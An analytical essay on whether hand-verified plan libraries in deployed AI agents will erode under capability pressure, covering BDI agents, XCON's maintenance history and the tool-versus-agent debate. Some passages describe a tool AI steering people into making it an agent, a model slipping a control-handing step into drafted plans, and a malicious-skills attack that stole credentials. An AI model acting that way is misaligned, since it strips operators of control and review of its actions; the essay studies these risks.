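# Will capability pressure erode hand-verified plan libraries in deployed AI agents?

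## What a hand-verified plan library is

A plan library is a stored set of procedures that an AI agent chooses from when it gets a task. An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as paying a refund, steering a robot or changing a database, rather than only returning text. Some agents can act only through their library, so they stop or pass the task to a person when no stored procedure fits. A library is hand-verified if people have read and tested every procedure before the agent may use it. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does, then knows in advance almost everything the agent can do.

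Engineers have built agents on this pattern since the 1980s, for many years because computing a new plan for each task was too slow. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, since they can write workable plans for many tasks on the spot. An agent allowed to follow these plans can do more, or do the same work for less money. *Capability pressure* is the resulting incentive to loosen the restriction to verified plans. Whether hand-verified libraries will withstand it is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as one.

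A *plan* is a procedure that fixes which actions an agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. Writers on language models often use the word more narrowly. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reusable procedures for agents, uses "plan" only for a one-off breakdown of a task. The older, wider sense used here includes stored procedures. *Hand verification* means that a person checks, before a plan is used, that it does what it should and nothing harmful. Approving a running agent's actions one by one is supervision, a different safeguard. A *curated* plan is one that people wrote or selected and keep up to date, though nobody may have checked it for harm. In *runtime generation*, the agent writes its own plan when the task arrives.

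### Shuttle manuals and BDI agents

The design goes back to work for NASA at SRI International, a research institute in California. Space shuttle crews handled faults by following written malfunction procedures, full of conditional steps and jumps to other pages. Georgeff and Lansky (1985), in *Development of an Expert System for Representing Procedural Knowledge*, encoded some of these procedures for the shuttle's reaction control system, the small thrusters that steer it, so that a program could follow them. The order of steps was important. In one leak procedure, the crew had to open all the manifolds after connecting the aft thrusters to another engine system, and skipping this step could have been catastrophic.

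Each encoded procedure had an invocation condition, which specified when the program could start it. The program could not choose procedures by their effects alone because, as Georgeff and Lansky pointed out, blowing up a fuel tank also reduces its pressure. They estimated that in about 10 to 20 percent of cases no malfunction procedure was appropriate, and controllers, engineers and astronauts had to devise a test themselves. *Coverage* is the share of incoming tasks for which a library holds a suitable plan, so the shuttle manuals had a coverage of about 80 to 90 percent. *Brittleness* is a sharp fall in performance just outside the cases a system was built for.

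Two years later the idea had become the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, tested on a mobile robot named Flakey. The system had a database of current facts, a set of goals, a set of stored procedures, and an interpreter that matched the procedures to the facts and goals and ran them. In the test, a person at a keyboard simulated a thruster fault while the robot was navigating a corridor. The robot interrupted its navigation and diagnosed the fault using the real shuttle procedures. Georgeff and Lansky stored procedures because planning from first principles meant searching an exponentially growing space of possibilities, which was too slow for a robot that had to react. They also reasoned that people learn much of what they know about how to do things through instruction or training, not by deriving it.

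Agents of this type became known as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, after the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. Each term names a data structure. Beliefs are the facts the program currently treats as true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the plans it has started but not finished. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) set out the general architecture. Rao (1996) defined AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language for such agents, and specified precisely how its programs run.

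### The execution cycle

The survey *Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and de Silva, 2013) defines a plan as a triple ⟨*t*, *c*, *b*⟩, where *t* is a trigger, *c* is a context condition and *b* is a body of steps. Its example of a journey to work shows how an agent uses such a plan.

1. An event arrives. It can be a new fact or a new goal, here the goal of travelling from home to the office.
2. The interpreter compares the event with the trigger of every plan in the library. Three plans have the trigger "travel from A to B": one drives, one rides a bicycle, one walks. The match sets A to home and B to office.
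3. The interpreter tests the context conditions against the agent's beliefs. Driving requires a car, riding requires a bicycle, and walking requires nothing. An agent with a car and no bicycle has two plans left.
4. The interpreter picks one of them and puts its steps on a stack.
5. The steps run one at a time. A step is either an action or a subgoal, and a subgoal joins the queue as a new event, for which the whole cycle starts again.
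6. If a step fails, the plan fails. Older interpreters then treat the goal as unachievable. Later ones, such as JACK and Jason, can try the remaining plans until one works or none is left.

A plan with trigger *t* and condition *c* is applicable to an event *e* under beliefs *B* when some assignment σ of values to variables makes the trigger match the event (*t*σ = *e*) and the condition follow from the beliefs (*B* ⊨ *c*σ). The cycle produces no new plans, so the goal fails when the agent runs out of stored ones.

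OASIS, an air-traffic system described by Rao and Georgeff, is an early example of this restriction. It was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995 with live radar data, and each arriving aircraft had its own software agent. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, such as flying low at full speed, but the agents could not choose that one because their plans contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories.

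The basic interpreter treats a goal as achieved when its plan finishes, without checking the result. A plan can therefore run to its last step and accomplish nothing, which Meneguzzi and de Silva call a silent failure. In such a system, the only assurance that the steps achieve the goal is the judgement of whoever wrote or checked the plan.

Meneguzzi and de Silva attribute the popularity of these libraries to how little computation they need. Georgeff and Lansky did want systems that people could verify, since space missions are long and expensive, but their customer was unusually demanding. Most builders chose the libraries for speed rather than safety, and being able to read everything the agent might do was a side benefit.

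### Why expert systems are a fair comparison, up to a point

Hand-verified libraries for language-model agents are too new to have much of a track record, but expert systems have one. An expert system is a program that applies the recorded knowledge of human specialists to a problem. That knowledge is usually stored in a *rule base*, a set of if-then rules such as "If the voltage has dropped by the same amount in every cell, test the humidity." The best-known commercial example is XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation. A rule base, like a plan library, contains only what somebody has written down, so it has no entry for a case that nobody foresaw. Georgeff and Lansky thought their own program was similar enough to an expert system to call it a "procedural expert system".

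They also explained a weakness of rule bases, which have no unit that corresponds to a whole procedure. To make rules fire in the right order, the author has to add bookkeeping conditions such as "the pattern test is done", and each rule's correctness then depends on the other rules that set those conditions. They wrote that one could never be certain a rule would not fire unexpectedly, and they dismissed the supposed modularity of rule bases as a myth. A plan keeps its sequence in one place, where a reader can follow it from start to finish.

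If they were right, a plan library should be easier to maintain than a rule base of the same size, and the recorded costs of expert systems will overstate the costs of a library. Rao and Georgeff offer some support. They say that developers can add plans without modifying the existing ones, and that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. That is a striking improvement, but Rao and Georgeff were promoting their own architecture, and FORTRAN code is easier to improve on than a proper rule base.

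Errors are also harder to stop in an agent than in many expert systems, which gave advice that a person could ignore. An agent carries out its plan directly, so an error that a specialist would have caught can empty a bank account or open the wrong valve.

### From fixed script to free generation

People use several designs that fall between an agent that can only replay a script and one that improvises everything. These designs differ in how much of the agent's behaviour a person can check beforehand.

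The fixed script is the strictest kind of plan. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a database migration in its advice to developers, where the instructions are one exact command and a ban on changing it. A parameterised plan leaves blanks, such as the A and B of the journey to work, and the agent fills them in when it knows the task. *Agent Skill best practices*, a guide for Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, recommends scripts with parameters where one approach is usually best but the details vary.

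With free composition, people verify the individual steps and the agent arranges them. *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)* (Meneguzzi and Luck, 2009) describes an extension of Rao's language that does this. When no stored plan fits, a planning program looks for a sequence of existing lower-level plans that leads from the current state to the goal. Even Flakey did a little of this in 1987. One stored procedure called for a route, the robot worked it out from a map of the corridors, and other stored procedures carried it out leg by leg.

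Further along, the agent writes an entire plan, which a person or a program must check before the agent can proceed. *Machine checking* means a program's test or proof that a plan meets a written specification. Under free generation, the model chooses each action based on the last result, without waiting for a check. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* separates "workflows", which follow a path set by code written in advance, from "agents", which control their own process. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between static and dynamic workflows.

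Strictly, parameterised plans are the most flexible plans that can be verified whole by hand. With anything more flexible, no person has seen the complete sequence before the task arrives. The classic BDI agent slightly exceeds this limit, because a subgoal can call any plan with a matching trigger, and the author of the outer plan may not have considered them all. In a small library, a careful reader can still trace the possibilities.

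### Four hard cases

Real designs mix these positions. Suppose an online shop has a verified refund plan whose last step sends the customer a message that the model writes. Nobody has checked the message, but the plan fixes the actions and their order, so the agent is within its library. The message could still cause harm, for example by making a false promise or insulting the customer. Now suppose the model instead fills in the blank in a step called "run this database query". The plan still shows one line with one field, but the model can do whatever the database permits, so this is runtime generation inside a verified wrapper. The distinction depends on whether the content of the field can change which actions follow.

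Verifying individual steps does not verify their combinations. "Read customer file" and "send email" are each harmless, but an agent that may run them in sequence can mail a customer's file to a stranger, even if each step was approved with care. The combinations also multiply quickly. Fifty steps, for example, make 2,450 ordered pairs and 117,600 ordered triples. Meneguzzi and Luck warn that newly composed plans may interact badly with those already in the library. Plans can be added without changing the old ones, as Rao and Georgeff point out, and the software will keep running, but the old safety review may no longer hold. A library of verified steps with free composition therefore does not meet the definition unless a further rule blocks the dangerous sequences, such as a ban on outgoing messages after the agent reads personal data.

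An agent can combine a fully verified library with a generative fallback, a design older than language models. Propice-plan, a 1999 system that Meneguzzi and de Silva describe, called a planner whenever the stored plans offered no option. Calling such an agent "restricted" is misleading. If the library covers 85 percent of tasks, the agent is unrestricted on the other 15 percent, which are by construction the tasks nobody foresaw. AgentSpeak(PL) also stores each newly composed plan in the library and consults it before the planner the next time, so measured coverage rises while the share of plans that a person has checked falls. The shuttle's fallback was people, which leaves the restriction intact.

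The last case is now the most common. A *skill* is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that a language-model agent loads for a kind of task. Anthropic had hundreds in active use internally by June 2026, according to its *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026). The formal definition of a skill is much like that of a BDI plan. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple (*C*, π, *T*, *R*), where *C* is the condition for using it, π the policy that produces the actions, *T* the condition for stopping and *R* the interface through which other programs call it. They note that *C* and π correspond to the context conditions and recipes of BDI agents. But π may be ordinary prose, which a language model reads to work out what to do, whereas a BDI interpreter executes the body of a plan as written.

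The published standard leaves most of a skill's content open. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a directory with a file named SKILL.md and makes scripts optional. It places no restrictions on the format of the instructions, and its field for pre-approved tools is experimental, with support that varies between agents. The programmer Simon Willison called the document "heavily under-specified" in a blog post, though he liked its brevity (Willison, 2025). Anthropic aptly compares writing a skill to putting together an onboarding guide for a new hire. A manager who approves the guide has not approved everything the new hire will do. Anthropic also advises developers to test a skill with every model they plan to use, because its effect depends on the model, so even a thorough check goes out of date when the operator changes models. Most prose skills are best described as curated, but a skill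 that only runs a fixed script can be fully hand-verified if the agent has no other way to act.

### Four kinds of erosion

*Erosion* is the loss of the restriction. The simplest case is abandonment, in which the operator drops the library. For example, the online shop deletes its forty verified refund plans and gives the model direct access to the payment tools. Erosion can also happen while the library stays in place.

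Bypass happens more slowly. Suppose the shop keeps its forty plans and adds a generative model as a fallback for the one request in twenty that fits none of them. The shop then expands into countries with different return rules. A year later the fallback handles half of all requests, though nobody has edited a plan or decided to trust the model more.

With dilution, the library keeps its role, but its plans are checked in name only. Reviewers approve plans they have only skimmed, or the operator assumes somebody has checked a plan because it appears in a catalogue. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack named ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace for agents and stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. The attack shows what an operator can let in by treating a listing as verification, though it is not evidence that a once-careful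 check had decayed.

Substitution means that machines write or check the plans in place of people. AgentSpeak(PL) generated plans by machine in 2009, on a small scale. Today an operator might have one model draft new refund plans overnight and a second model review them before the shop opens. Substitution need not make the agent more dangerous, since a machine proof can be more thorough than a tired person's review. But the assurance then rests on the specification and the checking program instead of on a person checking the plans by hand.

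Of these, only abandonment would show up in a diagram of the system. To find the others, an auditor would have to ask what share of the agent's actions last month came from plans a person had checked, who checked them, and how long the checks took.

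## The argument that operators will give up the restriction

The case for erosion comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Demand reaches beyond any library's coverage.
2. Keeping a library correct costs more as the library grows and as the world changes.
3. Operators eventually stop paying that cost.
4. Runtime generation becomes good and cheap enough to take over.
5. Nothing else, such as a law or an insurer, holds the restriction in place.

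Therefore operators will give up the restriction, or let it lapse without ever deciding to.

All five premises are plausible for the online shop with forty refund plans. Customers make requests that no plan covers, return rules change, the employee who wrote the plans leaves, and a language model can work out a sensible refund by itself. No regulator asks who wrote the refund procedure. But regulators examine hospital drug pumps before anyone may sell them, so premise 5 looks false for those devices from the start.

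Most kinds of erosion need only part of the argument:

| Kind of erosion | Premises it needs | What can be false |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1, 4, 5 | The library may be cheap to keep and in perfect order, yet handle a shrinking share of the work. |
| Abandonment | 2, 3, 4, 5 | The library may cover every task, but the operator no longer wants to pay for it. |
| Dilution | 2, 3, 5 | Models need not be able to write plans at all. Tired reviewers are enough. |
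| Substitution | 2, 3, 5 and a weaker form of 4 | A model has to write or check plans well, but it can do so overnight, before any task arrives. |

Better maintenance tools would therefore not help prevent bypass, and a halt in AI progress would not help prevent dilution. Only premise 5 appears in every row. An outcome that requires more premises is also less likely, other things being equal. Suppose each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true for some operator, independently of the others. The probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, while the probability that the three behind bypass hold is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because the premises are not independent in practice. For example, an operator whose upkeep costs are rising is more likely to stop paying them.

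An operator can also switch an agent off without replacing it. Premises 2 and 3 are enough to explain that decision, which leaves no unrestricted agent running. A retired expert system is therefore evidence about the burden of upkeep, but it provides little evidence about premise 4 unless something more flexible took over its work.

### The dispute over tool AI

People argued about a similar restriction long before language models could act. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the group assumed advanced AI would be an "agent" and neglected a safer design, the "tool". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore.

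A later post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces his definition of tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then explains the action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the calculation and leave out the execution in nearly all modern software.

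Karnofsky had already heard a version of the argument from capability pressure, that developers would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He answered that such developers would be knowingly ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In effect, he wanted to make premise 5 false. But he was also happy for people to loosen the restriction gradually. A tool that needed more data could collect it with less and less human review, as experience showed which review steps were safe to skip. Karnofsky considered this sensible engineering, but erosion might also begin this way.

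Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software never asks for permission. He gave the examples of a computer reallocating its memory, a car adjusting its fuel mix and a trading program placing orders within microseconds. Asking for human advice, he wrote, is usually impractical or adds too little. These are good counterexamples to Karnofsky, but they do not help the case against plan libraries. Engineers wrote and tested the memory allocator and the fuel controller before anyone used them. Such programs follow human-written procedures without supervision, which suggests that this arrangement can be very stable.

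Another of Yudkowsky's points does apply to plan libraries. If a player asks why a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the honest answer is a search tree with billions of branches, too many for the player to check. A reviewer who has to approve machine-written plans could face the same problem and might end up approving them on trust.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that the pressure comes from the system itself. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan need not say so openly. It could arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. One commenter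 objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that the plan it suggests before stopping can still be one that makes it an agent.

A BDI interpreter cannot go wrong in this way, because it does not search for new plans and its library contains no plan for its own release. A language model that drafts plans for the library might, for example by including the step "ask the model what to do next". That step could look efficient to a busy reviewer, but it would hand the rest of the task to the model. Another commenter on Armstrong's post raised a concern much closer to capability pressure as operators experience it, asking how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

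### Gwern's two arguments

The best-known statement of the case is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in which the essayist Gwern called reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium". Gwern argues that agents are worth more economically than tool AIs and also become more intelligent.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. If a trading system spends half its time waiting for a human overseer, for example, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. As the machine part improves, removing the person becomes more valuable, even if the replacement is worse in some respects.

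Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, were increasingly deciding games. The people still involved mainly prepare opening books, which are stored sequences of moves for the start of the game. An opening book is a curated plan library, so in this case people kept writing plans after they had stopped supervising the moves. The stakes in chess are low, though, because a bad plan can only lose a game.

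The intelligence argument is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what experiments to run. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can match any tool, since it can always choose to only give advice, and can do better wherever action helps. Gwern's conditions for this include enough data for the agent to learn when it should not act.

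Gwern also concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he insists that the pressure will remain. This is a large concession, because premise 5 is that nothing will prevent operators from giving in, and an operator under constant pressure may still never give in.

Karnofsky moved partway towards this side. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible. Catalini (2026) makes a more recent version of the economic argument, calling the present human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable". Catalini also predicts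 that profits will move towards whatever stays scarce, including reliable verification and the ability to insure outcomes. If that is right, some operators will find checked plans worth paying for, which counts against premise 3.

### Barak's forklift

Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report, which Gwern lists as a contrary view, that narrow tools would win economically. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reply, based on specialisation, in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). Barak is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. In his view, a pretrained language model is a forklift for intelligence, and any person or program that uses it gains its ability.

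Barak's argument depends on his estimate that 99.9 percent of the computation for a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 goes into learning to predict text. The rest goes into the fine-tuning and prompting that turn the predictor into an agent. He did not think developers could get the same result by having the model learn from action, because nobody can run trillions of training steps if each has to wait for something to happen in the world.

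He accepts that people will build agents, and he does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. In the comments on the post, a critic replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it.

On Barak's forklift picture, an agent restricted to a plan library is more useful, but the restriction is also easier to remove. An operator can use a very capable model without letting it write any plans. The model reads a customer's rambling email, recognises a claim for damaged goods, selects the right refund plan and fills in the order number. So the restriction need not make the agent stupid, which weakens much of Gwern's intelligence argument. But the same model could probably write the refund plan too, and to allow this, the operator would have to change only the thin layer around the model.

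### Who writes the plan

All these writers were mainly arguing about whether an AI system should act. An agent restricted to a plan library already acts, often with nobody watching, and the restriction is about who writes the plan. When astronauts follow a printed shuttle manual, people both write the procedure and carry it out. Google Maps produces a route and a person drives it. With a plan library, people write the procedure and the agent carries it out, while an unrestricted agent also writes its own plans.

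Gwern's economic argument is considerably weaker for plan libraries, because the reviewer works before the task arrives and so adds no delay when the agent runs. Only tasks outside the library still have to wait for a person. Suppose the library covers 85 percent of requests, each covered request takes one minute, and every other request waits four hours. The average is then about 37 minutes, and nearly 98 percent of that time comes from the uncovered requests. An operator in this position has little reason to change the verified plans but a strong reason to add a fallback that generates plans for uncovered requests, so the pressure is mostly to bypass the library.

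Gwern's proof transfers better, at least for average performance. An unrestricted agent can run the stored plans when they are best and write its own when they are not. But it has to recognise which case it is in, and extra options that improve the best outcome can also make the worst one worse. An operator that uses a library for safety wants certain options to be unavailable, and greater flexibility does not restore that protection.

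The argument about learning by acting partly applies here. A restricted agent never tries a new procedure, so its operator gets no evidence from deployment about better ones. But a developer can let an unrestricted agent explore in a simulator and have a person check the best procedure it finds before adding it to the library. This is slower than learning during deployment, and the delay matters more where conditions change quickly.

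### What agents have done since

In April 2023 it was still hard to say which side of the "tool versus agent" debate had been right. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), one participant thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because language models had turned out very general and yet "extremely non-agentic". Others expected the models to become more agentic soon.

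Gwern was right about the direction of change. Anthropic reported that by 2026 the share of projects showing coding-agent activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a "Tool World" and an "Agent World" as boundary cases for the economy, but deployment has moved well away from pure tools.

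People also supervise agents less as they get used to them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on millions of interactions, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The Decoder, a news site that covered the study, reported that new users automatically approved every action in about 20 percent of sessions and that more experienced users gave the agent more freedom.

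In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each action on several subscription plans. In October, it extended this to most Claude apps. In Anthropic's tests, the automated check had caught more dangerous commands than manual review. The change resembles substitution, and it may well have made the product safer.

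These findings are weaker evidence for erosion than they first appear. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people use it more. Programmers can also test code and undo many mistakes, which is not true of a payment or an injection. Most importantly, the users in these studies gave up supervision of single actions, and there is no sign that they had a hand-verified library. The studies therefore cannot show how readily an operator would abandon one.

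However, working time increased smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic concluded from this that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Habit and caution evidently held users back for a while after the models were ready. Premise 5 may therefore be false in a given organisation for months or years and then become true without any change in the law.

### What would count as evidence

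Premise 1 depends on how much coverage each new batch of plans adds. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 kinds of request, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in English. Plans for the 100 most common kinds would cover 53 percent of requests, but plans for the 1,000 most common would cover only 76 percent. A real library whose coverage flattened out like this would support the premise. The main evidence against it would be operators who limit what people can ask for without losing customers. For example, a cash machine can handle every request because people can only choose from its menu.

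Total upkeep almost always rises with the size of a library, so a rise in the total alone would be little evidence for premise 2. Hours of upkeep per plan are more informative. If they rise because each change disturbs other plans, or because more plans go out of date each month, that supports the premise. If they stay flat, Rao and Georgeff were right that developers can add plans without reworking the old ones.

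Premise 3 needs its own evidence because even an expensive library may be worth its cost. The clearest evidence for it would be an operator that stops hiring replacements for maintainers who leave while the agent still runs on their plans. Decades of steady spending on upkeep would be evidence against it. A system that closed because its product was discontinued is not evidence either way.

To test premise 4, researchers can give the same tasks to agents with hand-written plans and to agents that write their own, then compare success and cost. The comparison also needs to count harmful errors, because one disastrous error can wipe out the savings from thousands of correct refunds. If a model matches the library's average success but makes more harmful errors, some operators will find it good enough, but others won't be able to use it.

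Premise 5 is the hardest to test, since a library may survive only because models are still worse at the job. Surveys that find fixed workflows in production are evidence against the premise only if operators keep their libraries even where an unrestricted agent would already do the same work better and more cheaply. The operator's reason also matters, because a legal duty to have a person check each plan can last for decades, while a library kept by a cautious manager may be dropped when that manager leaves.

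## How expert-system rule bases grew and what they cost to maintain

According to premise 2, a library takes more work to keep correct as it grows and as the world changes. The best-known test is XCON, the rule base that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. It became so hard to maintain that the company developed a new programming language to cope. But a medical laboratory later added more than twice as many rules to its own system as XCON had in 1987, and its staff spent only about three hours a week entering them. Much of the difference comes from how the rules in each system depended on one another.

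### XCON's growth

Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical order for its VAX-11 computers had about 90 components, and about a fifth of orders lacked something the machine needed. Technical editors worked out by hand where each part should go. Three attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed by December 1978, when John McDermott and a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University offered to build a prototype. The program was first called R1, and Digital later renamed it XCON.

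*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes the first two years. The prototype had 250 rules, took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

Six experts then checked its output on 50 real orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and Digital put the system into regular use in January 1980. People at the company expected it to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly before long. Instead, between May and December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders.

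The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the parts database, errors in the order as typed in, and confusion by the person filing the report. Only the first two were faults in the rule base, so roughly 16 percent of orders exposed a bad or missing rule, which is a lot for a system that had passed a careful inspection. McDermott attributed this to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

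| When | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that Digital tested and began using in 1980 |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | After repairs and new abilities |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over maintenance |
| Mid-1980s | 2,500 to 3,500 | More VAX models and the PDP-11 family |
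| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

The figures up to December 1980 come from McDermott. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1985), an account by a Digital employee, gives the figures of 1,000 and 2,500. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) gives 3,500, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives 6,200. An increase from 3,500 to 6,200 in one year looks too large, so the lower figure was probably out of date when it appeared, or else people counted the rules differently.

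The rule count in the table falls only once, when McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in about four person-months, partly to use a better version of its language, OPS. They found they could drop about 100 rules that tested for completed goals. The new version of OPS made another 50 unnecessary, and the group removed about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying. They also added 50 rules, some of them for new abilities. The rewritten program could do more than the old one with two-thirds as many rules. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted rule base that is hard for people to read, and he expected the program to need more rewrites.

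The rule base also grew because people asked the system to do more. Of the 350 or so rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 let the program handle incomplete orders in a new way, follow special instructions from large customers, and plan the layout of cabinets in a room. Bobrow and colleagues give a similar breakdown for the 2,500 rules added to the original system. About half refined the system's knowledge or its output, another 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the job itself. An operator who widens a plan library's coverage will have more upkeep to do, but on a library that can handle more work.

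McDermott's early experience partly counts against premise 2, because XCON was still easy to extend at 850 rules. The group added the new treatment of incomplete orders and the handling of customers' special instructions with almost no change to the existing rules, although nobody had planned for either.

### Staff, training and savings

Digital's maintenance group had 12 people in its first year: a manager, three people to collect data on components, five to maintain and develop the program, and three to organise how the rest of the company used it. The five who worked on the program had very mixed backgrounds, and each needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language.

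Polit describes the handover as successful but difficult. Most of the group were engineers with no expertise in AI, and they needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance. The XCON maintainers had no time for a second expert system, which helped salespeople put orders together, so Digital had to train more people. It then set up a formal programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

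Bobrow and colleagues report that Digital invested over 50 person-years in turning the prototype into a system of about 3,500 rules. That works out at a net gain of about 56 rules per person-year, or one every four working days. The effort presumably also went into rewriting old rules, collecting data and dealing with users, so writing a rule probably took less time than this, but an operator has to pay for those activities too.

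In return, XCON configured over 97 percent of VAX-11 orders, more quickly and accurately than before. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, an undated course page from Middlesex University, puts the savings at $25 million a year, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986. A course text from the University of Auckland repeats Digital's claim of about $40 million a year. Neither figure is very reliable, and Digital, which sold computers to AI researchers, benefited from XCON's fame. Still, the savings probably far exceeded the cost of maintenance. At $200,000 per person-year, a generous assumption for the time, 50 person-years would have cost $10 million, less than half of one year's savings on the lower estimate. Bobrow and colleagues also judged the maintenance cost high but very worthwhile.

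Digital reportedly almost cancelled the XCON project three times because the prototype kept making mistakes when people had expected an instant expert. The danger to XCON therefore came from disappointment with its early performance, and Digital kept paying for upkeep as the rule base grew.

### Why one change disturbs other rules

An OPS program keeps a shared store of current facts, called working memory. On each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions match the facts, picks one and carries out its actions. These actions add, change or delete facts, so different rules match on the next cycle. Rules do not call each other by name, so a person reading one rule cannot see which others depend on it.

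Suppose the online shop ran on such rules. One rule marks a parcel as "late", a second refunds the postage on late parcels, and a third sends an apology for them. During a postal strike, somebody adds a rule that deletes the "late" mark so that the shop does not refund postage for delays it did not cause. Customers also stop getting apologies, although nobody changed the apology rule.

*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a way to trace the effects of a new rule. The system, also written in OPS, turned astronomers' proposals into detailed parameters for scheduling the telescope. Eight months after the system went into operation, its developer handed it to a colleague who had little experience of the project. The rules were already in separate files by purpose, which made it easy for the new maintainer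 to find examples to copy but did not help with the harder problem of working out what a new rule would affect elsewhere.

In their analysis, rule *j* "feeds" rule *i* if an action of *j* produces a pattern that matches a condition of *i*. These links form a network. In one of their examples, R1 creates a fact that R2 and R3 need, and R6 creates one that R3, R4 and R5 need. A new rule that deletes both kinds of fact can stop R2, R3, R4 and R5 from running. The maintainer finds these four rules by looking up which rules create the deleted facts and then which other rules use them.

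Lindenmayer and colleagues also defined a measure of coupling, *d*, as the number of arrows *L* divided by *n*², where *n* is the number of rules. If *d* stays the same as the rule base grows, the average rule feeds *L*/*n* = *dn* others. With *d* at 0.1 percent, that would be fewer than one other rule in a base of 750 but about six in a base of 6,200, and the total number of arrows would have grown 68-fold. If the people writing the rules instead keep each rule's connections to a small fixed number, a change disturbs no more rules in a large base than in a small one. Premise 2 depends heavily on whether the connections per rule grow with the rule base. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool to measure this, so their paper explains the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

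XCON's maintainers found changes harder as the system grew. Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, summarises an analysis of why. Configuration has to happen in a certain order, but OPS has no direct way to specify one. Over the years, developers had used various tricks to make rules run in sequence, and newcomers had to recognise each one. Some rules also served more than one situation, so anyone changing a rule could not be sure what it was originally for. Georgeff and Lansky had complained about the same kind of bookkeeping conditions, and a plan that lists its steps in order avoids many of them.

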